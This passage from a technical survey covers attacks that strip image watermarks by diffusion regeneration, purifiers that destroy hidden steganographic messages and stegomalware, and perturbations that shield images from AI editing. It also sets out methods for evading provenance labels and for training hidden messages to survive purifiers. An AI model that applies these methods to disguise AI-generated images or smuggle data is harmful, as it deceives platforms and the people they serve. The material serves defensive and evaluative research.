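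Most detectors count how many bits of a message they read correctly, but Tree-Ring has no message. Its detector runs the diffusion process backwards to estimate the initial noise, measures how close the noise is to the ring pattern, and computes a p-value. *MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter test. Its watermark is a QR code containing a description of the image and a digital signature, which anyone can check with a public key. The check fails if a single bit of the signature is wrong after error correction.

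*Image Watermarks Are Removable Using Controllable Regeneration from Clean Noise* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures how far six watermarks move an image from its unmarked version. StegaStamp and Tree-Ring move it much further than the rest, both in pixel values and in the latent space of a diffusion model. This distance largely determines how well regeneration works.

### What added noise guarantees

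Zhao, Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on every possible detector in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023). Let Δ be the ℓ₂ distance between a watermarked image and the same image without the watermark. The attacker encodes the watermarked image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ, and reconstructs a picture from the result. Suppose the encoder multiplies the distance between the two versions by at most L. If a detector wrongly flags a share F of unmarked images that have gone through the same process, the share T of watermarked ones it can flag is at most

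T ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(F) + LΔ/σ)

where Φ is the bell-curve function from certified smoothing. The proof uses the same geometry. After noising, the marked and unmarked versions form two clouds of equal width, with centres no more than LΔ apart. The best possible test measures position along the line between the centres, and the formula gives its success rate. Nothing the denoiser does afterwards can bring back information that the noise has destroyed.

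A detector that allows 1% false alarms can catch at most 9% of the regenerated images if LΔ/σ is 1, and at most 3% if it is 0.5. If LΔ/σ is 5, the limit is above 99%, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee that the attack will work.

The theorem therefore assumes that the watermark moves the image by a small, bounded distance. It also assumes that the denoiser receives nothing from the watermarked image except the noisy version.

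The guarantee requires far more noise than attackers use, even for faint watermarks. A watermark with a PSNR of 40 dB changes each value in a 512 × 512 colour image by about 1% of the brightness range, which gives a distance of about 8.9 over all 786,432 values. If the attacker added noise directly to the pixels, lowering the limit to 9% would require noise almost nine times as strong as the whole brightness range. An encoder that discards much of the watermark reduces this requirement. But light regeneration probably succeeds mainly because real decoders are far from ideal detectors and, as with DiffPure, the denoiser has not learned the hidden pattern.

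The theorem guarantees little against Tree-Ring because the watermark's Δ is so large. Without the ring pattern, the same prompt would have started from different noise and could have produced a different arrangement of the scene. Adding enough noise to make those two images indistinguishable would also destroy the image the attacker wants to keep. The denoiser is also unlikely to undo the change, since the watermarked layout is as natural as the one it replaced.

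### Regenerating again, or from pure noise

If one light regeneration is not enough to remove a watermark, an attacker can repeat it. An, Ding and colleagues call this rinsing and tested it in their 2024 benchmark WAVES, which compares watermarks under a common set of attacks that goes beyond mild edits such as compression and cropping. Each extra pass disrupts the watermark further but also adds more redrawing errors.

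Liu and colleagues' method, CtrlRegen, discards the watermarked latent and starts from pure noise. To reproduce the picture, it guides the denoiser with an embedding of the original from an image-recognition network, which describes the content, and a black-and-white map of the edges, which fixes the layout. Neither can hold much of a faint pattern spread over the pixels. A variant, CtrlRegen+, starts from a partly noised latent instead, so the user can accept weaker watermark removal in exchange for a closer match to the original.

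The table gives the share of watermarked images that a detector still recognised at a 1% false alarm rate. SSL adjusts each image until a pre-trained network reads the right bits from it. The ordinary regeneration used a t* of 0.07.

| Watermark | One regeneration | Two regenerations | CtrlRegen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DwtDctSvd | 39% | 11% | 0% |
| RivaGAN | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| SSL | 39% | 10% | 6% |
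| Stable Signature | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| StegaStamp | 99% | 94% | 1% |
| Tree-Ring | 87% | 61% | 12% |

Before the attacks, the detection rate was at least 99% for every watermark. Stable Signature's detection rate rose after a second pass, which is hard to explain because its bit accuracy was close to chance after both passes.

CtrlRegen's images match the watermarked ones less closely, with a PSNR of about 19 dB, compared with 22 to 26 dB after one regeneration and 20 to 24 dB after two. Yet they scored higher on Q-Align, a model that rates the quality of images without comparing them to the originals. Liu and colleagues argue that many of the changes fit the scene well enough to look natural. That may be enough for an attacker who wants to disguise an AI-generated picture, but it is less useful to someone who wants an exact copy of a particular photograph.

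CtrlRegen starts from pure noise, which contains no watermark. Any trace of the ring pattern behind the 12% for Tree-Ring must therefore have come through the embedding or the edge map, which CtrlRegen computes from the watermarked picture. The edge map is the more likely route because it records the picture's layout, which Tree-Ring influences.

CtrlRegen did much worse against Tree-Ring in a later test. In *Disentangle and Drop*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran it on their own images and found that the detector still found the watermark in 78% of them. Both groups set the detector to a low false-alarm rate, so the results probably differ because of the images or how each group ran the attack. CtrlRegen's success against StegaStamp held up better, with bit accuracy falling to 55%.

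### SemanticRegen: keeping the subject and replacing its surroundings

Tallam, Cava and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Watermarks with Partial Regeneration using Semantic Information*, start from the idea that a few objects often carry most of a picture's meaning. If so, an attacker can keep those objects and redraw everything around them. SemanticRegen does this in three stages:

1. A captioning model answers questions about the main object, the background and the artistic style.
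2. A segmentation model finds the object named in the first answer and outlines it.
3. A language model condenses the answers into a short description of the setting, and an inpainting model draws a new background to match.

The attacker needs only the watermarked image, not the watermark's key or access to its detector. If an image has several main objects, SemanticRegen adds them to the protected area one at a time until it reaches a size limit, so that enough of the image is left to redraw. When the objects take up too much of the picture, the method may instead redraw them and keep the rest.

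Replacing the background can weaken even Tree-Ring, because its pattern is spread over the whole image and the detector needs the whole image to recover it. The new background comes from different noise, so only the protected objects can still contribute to the match. A picture with a small subject should therefore lose more of the watermark than a close-up portrait.

Tallam and colleagues tested the method on more than 1,000 prompts, using 1,000 in each comparison. They counted Tree-Ring as removed if the mean p-value was above 0.05, and the other three watermarks as removed if the decoder read fewer than 24 of 32 bits correctly. They also introduced masked SSIM, a score that measures how well the main objects survive. The last column of the table shows this score for the Tree-Ring images.

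| Attack | Tree-Ring, mean p-value | StegaStamp, bit accuracy | Stable Signature, bit accuracy | DWT/DCT, bit accuracy | Masked SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distortion | 0.00003 | 68% | 40% | 50% | 0.84 |
| One diffusion regeneration | 0.0013 | 91% | 50% | 50% | 0.92 |
| Four regenerations, strongest setting | 0.02 | 69% | 47% | 50% | 0.86 |
| SemanticRegen | 0.10 | 70% | 49% | 51% | 0.95 |

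SemanticRegen was the only attack to pass the test for all four watermarks, but it outperformed simple distortion only against Tree-Ring.

### How much of the watermark is gone

SemanticRegen's mean p-value of 0.10 is above the threshold but well below the 0.5 expected after complete removal. P-values for images without a watermark are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On average, SemanticRegen's images therefore still matched the ring pattern more closely than unmarked images would.

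The mean also doesn't show how many images evaded detection. Suppose 85% of them had a p-value of 0.01 and the other 15% had 0.61. The mean would be 0.10, but the detector would still catch 85% at the 0.05 threshold. Without a detection rate, SemanticRegen can't be compared fairly with CtrlRegen on Tree-Ring.

Whether SemanticRegen is the only successful attack also depends on the threshold. A detector that flags every p-value below 0.05 would wrongly flag one unmarked image in 20, which is too many for a platform checking millions of pictures. With a threshold of 0.01, the mean p-value of 0.02 after four strong regenerations would also count as removal. A platform that tolerated only one false alarm in a million would be even easier to evade.

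The bit-accuracy criterion is also lenient. At 70% accuracy, StegaStamp's decoder reads about 22 of 32 bits correctly on average. If each bit independently had a 70% chance of being correct, about a third of the images would still have 24 or more correct bits, enough for a detector that allows 1% false alarms. The same accuracy is stronger evidence of a watermark when the message is longer, since random guessing would get 70 or more of 100 bits right only about four times in 100,000. For Stable Signature and the DWT/DCT watermark, accuracy was near 50%, so their decoders could recover little.

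### How much of the picture is left

To calculate masked SSIM, Tallam and colleagues multiply the images before and after the attack by the same mask M, which blacks out the background, and compare the results:

mSSIM = SSIM(M · X, M · X_attacked)

SemanticRegen is designed to avoid editing the main objects, so a high score is almost guaranteed. Its score of 0.94 to 0.95 shows that the protected area stayed mostly intact, but doesn't show that the whole image did.

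The formula also raises the score because both images are black outside the objects, and SSIM gives identical black areas a perfect 1. If an object covers 30% of the image and has an SSIM of only 0.80, the overall score is about 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 1, or 0.94. The masked PSNR has the same problem, since averaging the error over the black area as well would add about 5 dB in this example. The black area raises the scores of other attacks too, which narrows the differences between them. One ordinary regeneration scored 0.92 even though it redraws the objects.

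Over the whole image, SemanticRegen's SSIM was 0.41 to 0.46 and its PSNR was 12.4 to 12.9 dB. A PSNR of 12.8 dB means that pixel values are typically off by about 23% of the brightness range, compared with about 11% for CtrlRegen at 19 dB. Such scores are unsurprising when the background has been replaced. Tallam and colleagues argue that global scores are a poor measure of whether the important content has survived, which is reasonable for a product shot or a character on a plain backdrop. In a news photograph, however, the background may show where and when something happened.

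The masked PSNR of 30 to 32 dB shows that the objects changed, since pixels copied directly from the original would score higher. The attack probably keeps the inpainting model's whole output, so the objects also pass through its autoencoder. This would also help explain why faint pixel watermarks disappeared even though the mask protected part of each image.

Tallam and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when the picture has a few main objects, a clearly separate background, and scenery like that in the inpainting model's training data. A landscape, a crowd or an abstract painting has no obvious subject to keep. Each stage also depends on the one before it, so if the captioning model names the wrong object, the segmentation model protects the wrong region and the inpainting model replaces the actual subject.

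### What it costs to redraw everything

Zhou and colleagues measured how much full regeneration degraded one MetaSeal image. Before the attack, the watermarked image had a PSNR of 35.58 dB and an SSIM of 0.965 compared with the unmarked original. Diffusion regeneration made the QR code unreadable but also lowered PSNR to 23.23 dB and SSIM to 0.909. The typical error per value roughly quadrupled, from 1.7% to 6.9% of the brightness range.

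This result comes from a single example, but it is close to the PSNR of 22 to 26 dB that Liu and colleagues found after one light regeneration. Zhou and colleagues argue that such damage makes the stolen picture less valuable. This is true if the buyer wants the exact work, but a picture with a PSNR of 23 dB may still be convincing.

MetaSeal is also easier to remove than most watermarks. Zhou and colleagues designed it to survive everyday processing but to break when someone alters the picture. It tolerates only light blur and high-quality JPEG compression, so its failure under regeneration is weak evidence about how well StegaStamp or Tree-Ring would hold up.

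### Removing less of the image

Attacks published in 2026 try to remove the watermark while changing less of the picture. *Hide&Seek* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) redraws only selected pixels. One network picks the pixels that, if altered, would most change the image's frequencies and its meaning, as measured by CLIP. Another then fills them in one by one, leaving the most influential until last. Each prediction builds on earlier ones, so errors accumulate and affect the most influential pixels the most.

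PSNR stayed above 30 dB in every test. The detection rate fell to 0% for HiDDeN and 3% for Stable Signature, but only to 52% for StegaStamp. Reversing the order of filling made little difference, raising StegaStamp's detection rate from 52% to 58% and PSNR by 0.7 dB.

StegaStamp survives better because its signal lies mostly in low frequencies, the broad variations in brightness and colour that light noise leaves visible. When a simpler version of Hide&Seek, which redraws whole patches, replaced 60% of the image in scattered patches, the detector still found StegaStamp every time. Replacing the same amount in connected areas cut detection to about 55%. With scattered gaps, the model can probably redraw the broad pattern from the surrounding pixels, much as an inpainting model can recreate an adversarial patch from its visible parts.

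Chen and colleagues also found that the method generalised poorly from photographs to anime images, although adding anime images to the training data should help. The method took about 13 seconds per image, slightly less than diffusion regeneration.

Li and colleagues' DnD ("disentangle and drop") uses a network that splits an image into a greyscale-like structure and a residual, and learns to put the watermark into the residual. It then rebuilds the picture almost entirely from the structure, with a very light diffusion pass and a repair network at the end. The user doesn't need to know anything about the watermark on a given picture, but the developer needs access to working watermarks because training requires pairs of marked and unmarked images.

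The next table gives Li and colleagues' comparison. The first two columns are averages over six watermarks that carry bits, and the last is for Tree-Ring alone.

| Attack | Bit accuracy | PSNR | Tree-Ring images no longer detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CtrlRegen | 52% | 21.3 dB | 22% |
| Diffusion regeneration | 59% | 24.1 dB | 15% |
| Learned compression, 2018 model | 60% | 29.4 dB | 2% |
| Learned compression, 2020 model | 62% | 30.7 dB | 4% |
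| DnD | 60% | 29.0 dB | 47% |

DnD was clearly the best attack on Tree-Ring, though the watermark was still detectable in more than half the images. On the other watermarks it did no better than the 2018 neural compression model, which wasn't trained to remove watermarks, though DnD's SSIM was higher (0.90 compared with 0.85). The compressors' success also shows how much these comparisons depend on settings. In Tallam and colleagues' tests, an attack of the same kind left StegaStamp's bit accuracy at 99%, whereas here it fell to about 63%.

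Aistov and colleagues target in-generation watermarks more directly. Their attack encodes the image into a diffusion model's latent space, replaces some of the low frequencies there with random noise or with frequencies from a regenerated copy of the image, and decodes the result. They prove that the attack changes the image by no more than the autoencoder's ordinary reconstruction error plus a constant times the size of the replaced part, so a small, well-placed replacement can limit the damage.

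The attack removed or substantially weakened several of the six watermarks tested. It requires more access than regeneration does, because the attacker uses the model that generated the picture and queries the detector to find out which frequencies matter. A company could make this harder by keeping its detector private or limiting queries.

### How watermark designers have responded

One defence is to include regeneration in the watermark's training. *BiSLW* (Pandit, 2026) splits an image's latent into low and high frequencies and embeds the same message in both. A separate decoder reads each half, and the detector averages their outputs. During training, the system applies compression, blur, noise, cropping or diffusion regeneration to the marked image and penalises any bits it then misreads. It also penalises differences between the two decoders' outputs.

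BiSLW's bit accuracy was 96% after regeneration at t* = 0.25 and 92% at t* = 0.5. LaWa, an earlier latent watermark, scored 94% and 89%. With a 32-bit message, 92% means about 29 correct bits, which guessing would achieve about once in 800,000 attempts. The watermark is faint, with a PSNR of 37.4 dB.

These results may not carry over to stronger attacks. Liu and colleagues did not take uncontrolled regeneration beyond t* = 0.5, because they expected the output to be almost unrelated to the original picture by then. It is surprising that any decoder could read 92% of the bits at that level, so Pandit's regeneration may have been gentler than its t* suggests. BiSLW was also trained on this type of attack. CtrlRegen would be a harder test, because it starts from pure noise and so discards both frequency bands that carry the message.

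Researchers still disagree about where to put the signal. In *SpecGuard*, Alam, Islam and colleagues (2025) hide the message in an image's finest details and train the decoder to adapt its threshold for telling a 1 from a 0. They report that the watermark withstands regeneration. This conflicts with Chen and colleagues' argument that high-frequency signals are the easiest to remove, and with the weak performance of most such watermarks in the tests above. Pandit's results offer some support for using both high and low frequencies. Under a combination of ordinary distortions, accuracy was 93% with both bands, 90% with only the high band and 88% with only the low band.

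Gaussian Shading spreads its message through all of the initial noise without changing the noise's overall statistics. Aistov and colleagues found that it resisted their attack. They attribute this to the message being spread so widely that much of it remains when a limited set of frequencies is replaced. This may not protect it against an attack that redraws the whole image.

Zhou and colleagues question whether resistance to removal should be the goal of watermarking. Removing a watermark only leaves a picture without a known source, while forging one can get a company or an artist blamed for something they did not make. Resistance to removal also conflicts with resistance to forgery, because a watermark that survives more editing makes more altered versions of the picture look authentic. Their argument suits a photographer who wants to prove authorship and can keep the original file. It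 doesn't help a platform that relies on watermarks to label AI-generated images, because an attacker there only needs to remove the watermark.

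## Steganography: destroying a hidden message without finding it

To keep secret messages out of its network, a company can look for the images that carry them or alter every image that passes through. Altering every image works without knowing which ones carry a message, but it slightly degrades the harmless ones too. Diffusion and inpainting models destroy most hidden pictures with a moderate loss of fidelity. There is much less evidence that they can stop a short message from a sender who has practised against the same purifier.

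### Why purify every image

Stegomalware is malware that uses images to carry code, commands or stolen data past security software. Often part of it is already on the victim's computer, waiting for a particular image. Zuppelli, Manco and colleagues (2021), in *Sanitization of Images Containing Stegomalware via Machine Learning Approaches*, give the example of Magecart, which smuggled customers' payment details out of online shops inside the shops' own images.

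Detectors work very well on hiding methods that were in their training data. In *Stego Battlefield*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors on twelve hiding methods, seven for pictures and five for text. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of containers a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The two best detectors averaged above 0.96 for both kinds of secret and took about 1.5 milliseconds per image.

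The same detectors failed on hiding methods absent from their training data. StegNet, one of the two best, scored 0.98 on the method used to train it but between 0.01 and 0.06 on three others. Changing only the source of the photographs reduced its score on another method from 0.99 to 0.03. A sender can therefore evade detection by switching to a method the defender has no examples of.

Steganography researchers use the term "sanitisation" for purifying an image to destroy a hidden message. *SUDS* (2023) argues for it mainly on the grounds that a purifier doesn't need to recognise how the message was hidden. The purifier can run on a mail gateway or a web proxy, but it cannot reach images inside encrypted traffic, so Zuppelli and colleagues also suggest installing it on the web server that hosts the images.

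### What redrawing does to the lowest bits

Invoke-PSImage, a tool that attackers have used, hides a script in the four lowest bits of both the green and blue values of each pixel, so each pixel holds one byte, or one character. The table tracks an invented pixel in which the sender hides the letter "I".

| Stage | Green | Blue | Hidden byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 150 = 1001 0110 | 203 = 1100 1011 | none |
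| Container | 148 = 1001 **0100** | 201 = 1100 **1001** | 0100 1001 = "I" |
| After redrawing | 151 = 1001 **0111** | 198 = 1100 **0110** | 0111 0110 = "v" |

Redrawing moved each value by only three levels out of 255, too little to notice, but it changed the hidden letter. The four lowest bits repeat every 16 levels, so a purifier that typically moves values by about 13 levels, as the diffusion purifier in the next part does, leaves them close to random. A hidden byte then survives about one time in 256.

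A sender can protect the message by adding redundancy with an error-correcting code, the simplest of which repeats every bit. If the recipient reads a single copy correctly 60% of the time, a majority vote over 101 copies is right about 98% of the time, but the image holds about a hundredth as much data. Practical codes are more efficient. *Robust Steganography with Boundary-Preserving Overflow Alleviation and Adaptive Error Correction* (2024) lists several schemes for surviving JPEG compression, including one that combines adaptive error correction with a careful choice of where to embed. No code helps if the recipient reads each bit correctly only half the time, since that is no better than guessing.

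Learned hiding, in which a neural network hides one picture inside another, survives more alteration. The network spreads each secret pixel over a small neighbourhood, and its developers can train it with noise or compression between the hiding and revealing stages. Because the secret is a picture, it can lose a lot of accuracy and still be recognisable.

### DM-SUDS: one large dose of noise

Robinette and colleagues built DM-SUDS, apparently the first diffusion purifier for pictures hidden in other pictures. Its predecessor, SUDS, used a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short description and redraws it. This destroyed the hidden pictures but also damaged detailed images. DM-SUDS replaces the autoencoder with a ready-made diffusion model. It adds noise up to step 500 of 1,000 and removes it in a single denoising step.

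Robinette and colleagues use a schedule that adds noise more slowly than the standard one. Halfway through, the image keeps about 70% of its contrast, which corresponds to a t* of about 0.26 on the standard schedule. The diffusion model is trained without containers, so the purifier isn't tied to any hiding method.

The main test used 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images, with one image of each pair hidden in the other. The researchers compared least-significant-bit (LSB) hiding with two learned methods. Dependent deep hiding (DDH) adapts the secret to a particular cover, while universal deep hiding (UDH) encodes the secret once and can add it to any cover. After purification, they ran the matching decoder and measured the correlation between its output and the true secret. A correlation of 0.30 or less counts as removal. The table gives the correlation, followed by the purified image's PSNR.

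| Purifier | LSB | DDH | UDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise on the pixels | 0.02, 21.8 dB | 0.50, 21.1 dB | 0.39, 22.0 dB |
| Random noise on the wave patterns | 0.02, 24.2 dB | 0.83, 23.1 dB | 0.82, 24.4 dB |
| SUDS | 0.00, 23.0 dB | 0.24, 22.7 dB | 0.04, 23.3 dB |
| DM-SUDS | 0.01, 26.2 dB | 0.25, 24.9 dB | 0.04, 26.7 dB |

Plain noise destroyed LSB messages but left those hidden by learned methods partly readable. DM-SUDS removed the secrets about as well as SUDS did and preserved the images better. Its average PSNR was 12.69% higher (25.9 dB, compared with 23.0), which means the mean squared error was about half as large, and its SSIM was 11.49% higher. DM-SUDS took about 101 milliseconds per tiny image, while SUDS took less than one.

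The added noise was essential. When Robinette and colleagues ran the denoiser on the container without adding noise, but set it to assume heavy noise, the secret was still discernible. The amount of noise also mattered. With the little noise added at step 25, a boat in the secret picture remained visible, while the much heavier noise at step 1,000 left the purified image a blur. Fewer than half of the 40 settings they tried both removed the secret and preserved the image.

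DM-SUDS also worked on larger ImageNet pictures, 128 pixels wide, though each took about two seconds. The correlation fell to 0.04 for DDH but only to 0.30, exactly the limit, for PRIS. PRIS is designed to survive JPEG compression, and preparing for that kind of damage seems to help a secret survive another kind too.

### EBRA: erasing and repairing in nine passes

*Erase and Repair* (Liu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) uses inpainting to remove hidden pictures. Its method, EBRA, relies on two weaknesses of learned hiding. Each part of the secret picture sits in roughly the same place in the container as in the original picture, so erasing a region also erases that part of the secret. A whole picture also takes up so much of the available space that there is little room for backup copies elsewhere.

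Liu and colleagues exploited the lack of redundancy simply by replacing one pixel in every 36 with a random colour, which made the secret unreadable for three hiding methods. But the attack also lowered the container's PSNR to below 20 dB, and it failed against a version of UDH trained to survive random noise.

EBRA replaces larger regions and repairs them:

1. One network extracts the outlines from the container, and another extracts a coarse colour map.
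2. EBRA erases a set of squares, each 50 pixels wide, leaving gaps two squares wide between them.
3. An inpainting network fills the squares using the surrounding pixels and features from the outline and colour networks.
4. EBRA starts again from the original container with the next set of squares. After nine passes, it has a replacement for every pixel and joins the replacements together.

EBRA regenerates part of the image in each pass, without searching for the message. The finished image contains no original pixels, so the passes together amount to full regeneration.

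The outlines and colours come from the container, so they could carry some of the secret back into the image. Liu and colleagues checked this by removing both networks. PSNR for UDH containers fell from 30.8 to 25.4 dB, while the secret was about equally unrecognisable with and without the networks. The two maps therefore improve the repair without noticeably restoring the secret.

The researchers also asked 50 students whether they could see anything meaningful, such as hair or glasses, in recovered face photographs that had been hidden with UDH or one of six versions of it trained to withstand distortions. On average, the students could still make something out in 86% of cases after JPEG compression, 58% after random noise and 1% after EBRA. EBRA processed the nine versions of an image together in 7.75 milliseconds, much faster than DM-SUDS, although on different hardware.

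EBRA is weaker against secrets that affect the colour of the whole image. One hiding network, trained to hide secrets that survive an autoencoder, gave its containers a purple tint that carried part of the secret. EBRA reproduced the tint as if it were part of the photograph, so some of the secret survived. However, the tint was visible, which a sender would usually want to avoid. DiffPure has a similar weakness with colour shifts.

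### Images made from the secret itself

A sender can also generate a new image directly from the message instead of altering an existing one. *No Prompt, No Leaks* (2026) notes that this should in theory make the image harder to detect. Developers can't train a detector on pairs of clean and altered images, because no clean version exists. The purifier's task also changes, because it now has to preserve the generated image itself.

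*CRoSS* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an early example, used Stable Diffusion to turn a secret picture into a different-looking container image and back. Sun and colleagues found that compressing the container hardly changed the recovered secret, whose PSNR fell from 19.1 dB to 18.8 dB. But the recovered copy was poor even without compression, and CRoSS took almost 24 seconds per image.

*Training-Free Color-Aware Adversarial Diffusion Sanitization for Diffusion Stegomalware Defense at Security Gateways* (Frants and Agaian, 2025) tests a purifier against Pulsar, which hides bits in the random noise that a diffusion model adds while generating an image. The sender uses the message and a secret key to choose this noise, and an error-correcting code protects the message. To read it, the recipient has to retrace the generation process accurately.

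Their method, adversarial diffusion sanitization (ADS), attacks the recipient's decoder much as an adversarial perturbation attacks a classifier. The defender doesn't have the decoder, so ADS uses an ordinary denoiser as a stand-in. It adds the noise of a single diffusion step to the image x, giving x_t, and the denoiser estimates the clean image, g(x_t). ADS then measures the error of this estimate:

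L = average of (g(x_t) − x)²

It computes the gradient G of this error and changes x_t in the direction that increases it:

x_adv = x_t + ε · sign(G)

The formula for x_adv is the one from the panda example, applied to the noisy image. With ε = 0.01 on the scale from −1 to 1, it changes each value in the noisy image by little more than one level out of 255. Finally, the denoiser turns x_adv into the purified image.

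The sign function acts on red, green and blue separately, which can produce coloured speckle. A second version of ADS therefore changes the three values of each pixel together, by ε · G/‖G‖, where G is the pixel's three-part gradient and ‖G‖ is its length. Frants and Agaian describe this with quaternions, four-part numbers that can represent a colour as one unit, but the calculation is ordinary vector scaling.

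ADS was tested on 64 Pulsar images of churches, each 256 pixels wide and carrying 8,192 hidden bytes. A message counted as destroyed if more than 48% of its bits were wrong.

| Treatment | Messages destroyed | Bits wrong | PSNR | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 28.8% | no change | 0.3 |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 89.1% | 48.5% | 43.4 dB | 1.8 |
| JPEG, quality 70 | 100% | 49.3% | 37.5 dB | 1.7 |
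| One diffusion step, no attack | 7.8% | 47.0% | 50.5 dB | 27.7 |
| ADS, separate colours | 100% | 49.5% | 43.8 dB | 82.8 |
| ADS, linked colours | 98.4% | 48.6% | 46.3 dB | 82.9 |

ADS preserved the images better than JPEG at quality 70 but took about 50 times as long. Linking the colours makes the step smaller, because the three values share a change of ε instead of each moving by ε, and this may explain the higher PSNR. When Frants and Agaian halved the step for the version with separate colours, it destroyed the same 98.4% of messages with a PSNR of 46.5 dB. Linking the colours therefore had no measured benefit, although the researchers saw less grain in smooth areas.

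The test also favoured ADS because ADS used the same diffusion model that had generated the Pulsar images. The operator of a real gateway would not know which model the sender had used.

### When is a message destroyed?

A cut-off of 48% wrong bits is very generous to the sender. Even in the untouched Pulsar images, 28.8% of the bits were wrong on average, so a program hidden in them would probably not have run. When Robinette and colleagues tried DM-SUDS on text hidden in sound recordings, they counted a message as destroyed once more than 20% of its bits were wrong.

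Neither cut-off shows how much a better code could recover. Information theory gives a limit for this. If each bit is wrong independently with probability p, an ideal code can deliver at most

C = 1 + p · log₂(p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits of message per embedded bit. C is 1 when there are no errors and 0 when half the bits are wrong. At 20% errors it is still 0.28, so a message that counted as destroyed in the sound test could get through if the sender made it shorter and added a stronger code.

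The formula gives a limit of about 1,100 bytes per untouched image when applied to the average error rates in the ADS test. One diffusion step without the attack lowers this to about 22 bytes, and linked-colour ADS and JPEG at quality 90 both lower it to about 5. By this measure, the plain diffusion step removes most of the capacity, although it destroyed only 7.8% of messages by the original criterion. These are rough estimates because real errors may not be independent. Five bytes would still be enough for a numerical internet address or a short command.

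Hidden programs are much more fragile than pictures. If each bit of a 500-byte script has a 1% chance of being wrong, the script has practically no chance of surviving intact. At a 0.01% error rate, the chance is about 67%. But Zuppelli and colleagues point out that even a damaged script may contain a readable address from which the malware can download the rest.

They did not test whether scripts still ran after their own purifier, an autoencoder, had processed the images. Instead, they used a steganography detector, StegExpose, which flagged none of the purified images. This is weak evidence, because StegExpose misclassified 19% of images in another of their tests. Even when a detector finds nothing, the recipient may still be able to read the message. To check, the defender needs to run the actual decoder on the purified image and, if the message is a program, try to execute the result.

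When the hidden message is a picture, human observers can judge whether it has been destroyed better than a correlation threshold can, because someone may recognise a face in a picture that correlates poorly with the original. Of these groups, only Liu and colleagues used human observers.

### Senders who rehearse

All these results could change if the sender trains against the purifier. The sender controls both the network that hides the message and the one that reveals it, and many purifiers use public models. The sender can therefore put a copy of the purifier between the two networks during training and adjust both until the message survives. DM-SUDS would be easier to train against than DiffPure because it predicts the noise only once, whereas the sender would have to compute gradients through about 100 steps of DiffPure.

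Sun and colleagues tested whether hidden messages survive compression and resizing. DeepMIH, the best method in their benchmark for hiding pictures, normally recovers a secret picture almost perfectly, with a PSNR of 47 dB, but JPEG compression reduced this to about 10 dB. None of the five text-hiding methods recovered any message exactly after compression or resizing. When the researchers uploaded ten DeepMIH images to each of three social networks, the secrets survived on X and Instagram but not on Facebook, which compresses images more heavily.

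A sender can work out Facebook's compression settings by comparing an uploaded image with the downloaded copy. Sun and colleagues estimated the JPEG quality (about 90) and how Facebook reduces colour detail, then retrained DeepMIH with these steps included. Retraining raised the PSNR of the secret recovered after Facebook's compression from 9.8 to 20.9 dB, and its SSIM from 0.11 to 0.68. They recommend that platforms vary their compression at random to make such training harder.

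EBRA is the only purifier in this section that has been tested against a sender who trained to defeat it. Liu and colleagues measured how recognisable the secret was using visual information fidelity (VIF), which is 1 for identical images. Training UDH on a mixture of ordinary distortions did not help, leaving a VIF of 0.015 after EBRA. Training it against EBRA itself raised this to 0.157. Observers had recognised something in 97% of the ordinary UDH secrets after JPEG compression, where the average VIF was 0.065, so they could probably also have recognised something in the secrets that UDH hid after training against EBRA.

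The defenders then retrained EBRA with different settings, and the VIF fell to 0.036. Liu and colleagues conclude that the threat from such training is limited. But ordinary UDH secrets with a VIF of about 0.04 were still recognisable around one time in ten. A determined sender could also train against many versions of EBRA at once, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

The other groups tested their purifiers only against senders who had not prepared for them. PRIS, the hardest case for DM-SUDS, was designed to withstand JPEG compression, and Frants and Agaian used Pulsar unchanged. Zuppelli and colleagues acknowledge that encoding or redundancy could make their purifier less effective. Watermarking research is another reason for caution. Pandit's watermark was trained on diffusion regeneration and stayed readable after it, and a secret message can do harm even if it is shorter than a watermark.

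Even a perfect purifier cannot remove a message conveyed by the choice of picture if it preserves what the picture shows. Suppose the sender and recipient agree on a numbered list of 1,024 photographs. Sending one of them conveys ten bits, which survive purification as long as the recipient can tell which photograph it is.

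## Perturbations that protect images from AI training and editing

Artists and private individuals can add a perturbation to an image before publishing it, to stop other people from training an AI model on it or editing it with AI. Purification is usually a defense, but here it is used by the person who wants to misuse the image. Ordinary image generators can now remove several of these protections, and many watermarks, without any adaptation. The owner can't strengthen the protection on copies that other people already have.

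### How a cloak disrupts a model

The best-known tools, Glaze and NightShade, are for artists who don't want others to copy their style by fine-tuning an image generator on their work. According to the project page for LightShed, a removal method, people have downloaded the two tools more than 8.8 million times. Glaze makes it harder for a model to learn the style, while NightShade makes the model associate the style with unrelated concepts. PhotoGuard protects photographs from editing, such as when someone keeps the face from a portrait and has an inpainting model draw a fake arrest scene around it.

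These protective perturbations, or cloaks, usually target a latent diffusion model's encoder, its denoiser or both. Bala, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *DCT-Shield*, describe how PhotoGuard attacks the encoder. It looks for a small perturbation δ that minimises

‖E(x + δ) − E(x_blank)‖²

where x is the photograph, x_blank is a blank image and E is the encoder. People still see the portrait, but the editing model receives a latent close to that of a blank picture.

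Other attacks target the denoiser, which runs after the encoder. AdvDM raises the denoiser's error when it predicts the noise in the protected image, and Mist combines this with an attack on the encoder. Another version of PhotoGuard runs the whole editing process and pushes the edited picture towards an unrelated target. The gradient has to pass through every denoising step, so PhotoGuard uses only four. *Disrupting Diffusion-based Inpainters with Semantic Digression* (Son, Lee and Woo, 2024) reports that this still takes 19 minutes and 25 GB of graphics memory per image. The paper's own method, DDD, reduces the time to under six minutes by targeting only the early steps. Bala and colleagues found that attacking the full diffusion process did not work much better than attacking the encoder alone.

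### Purpose-built removal

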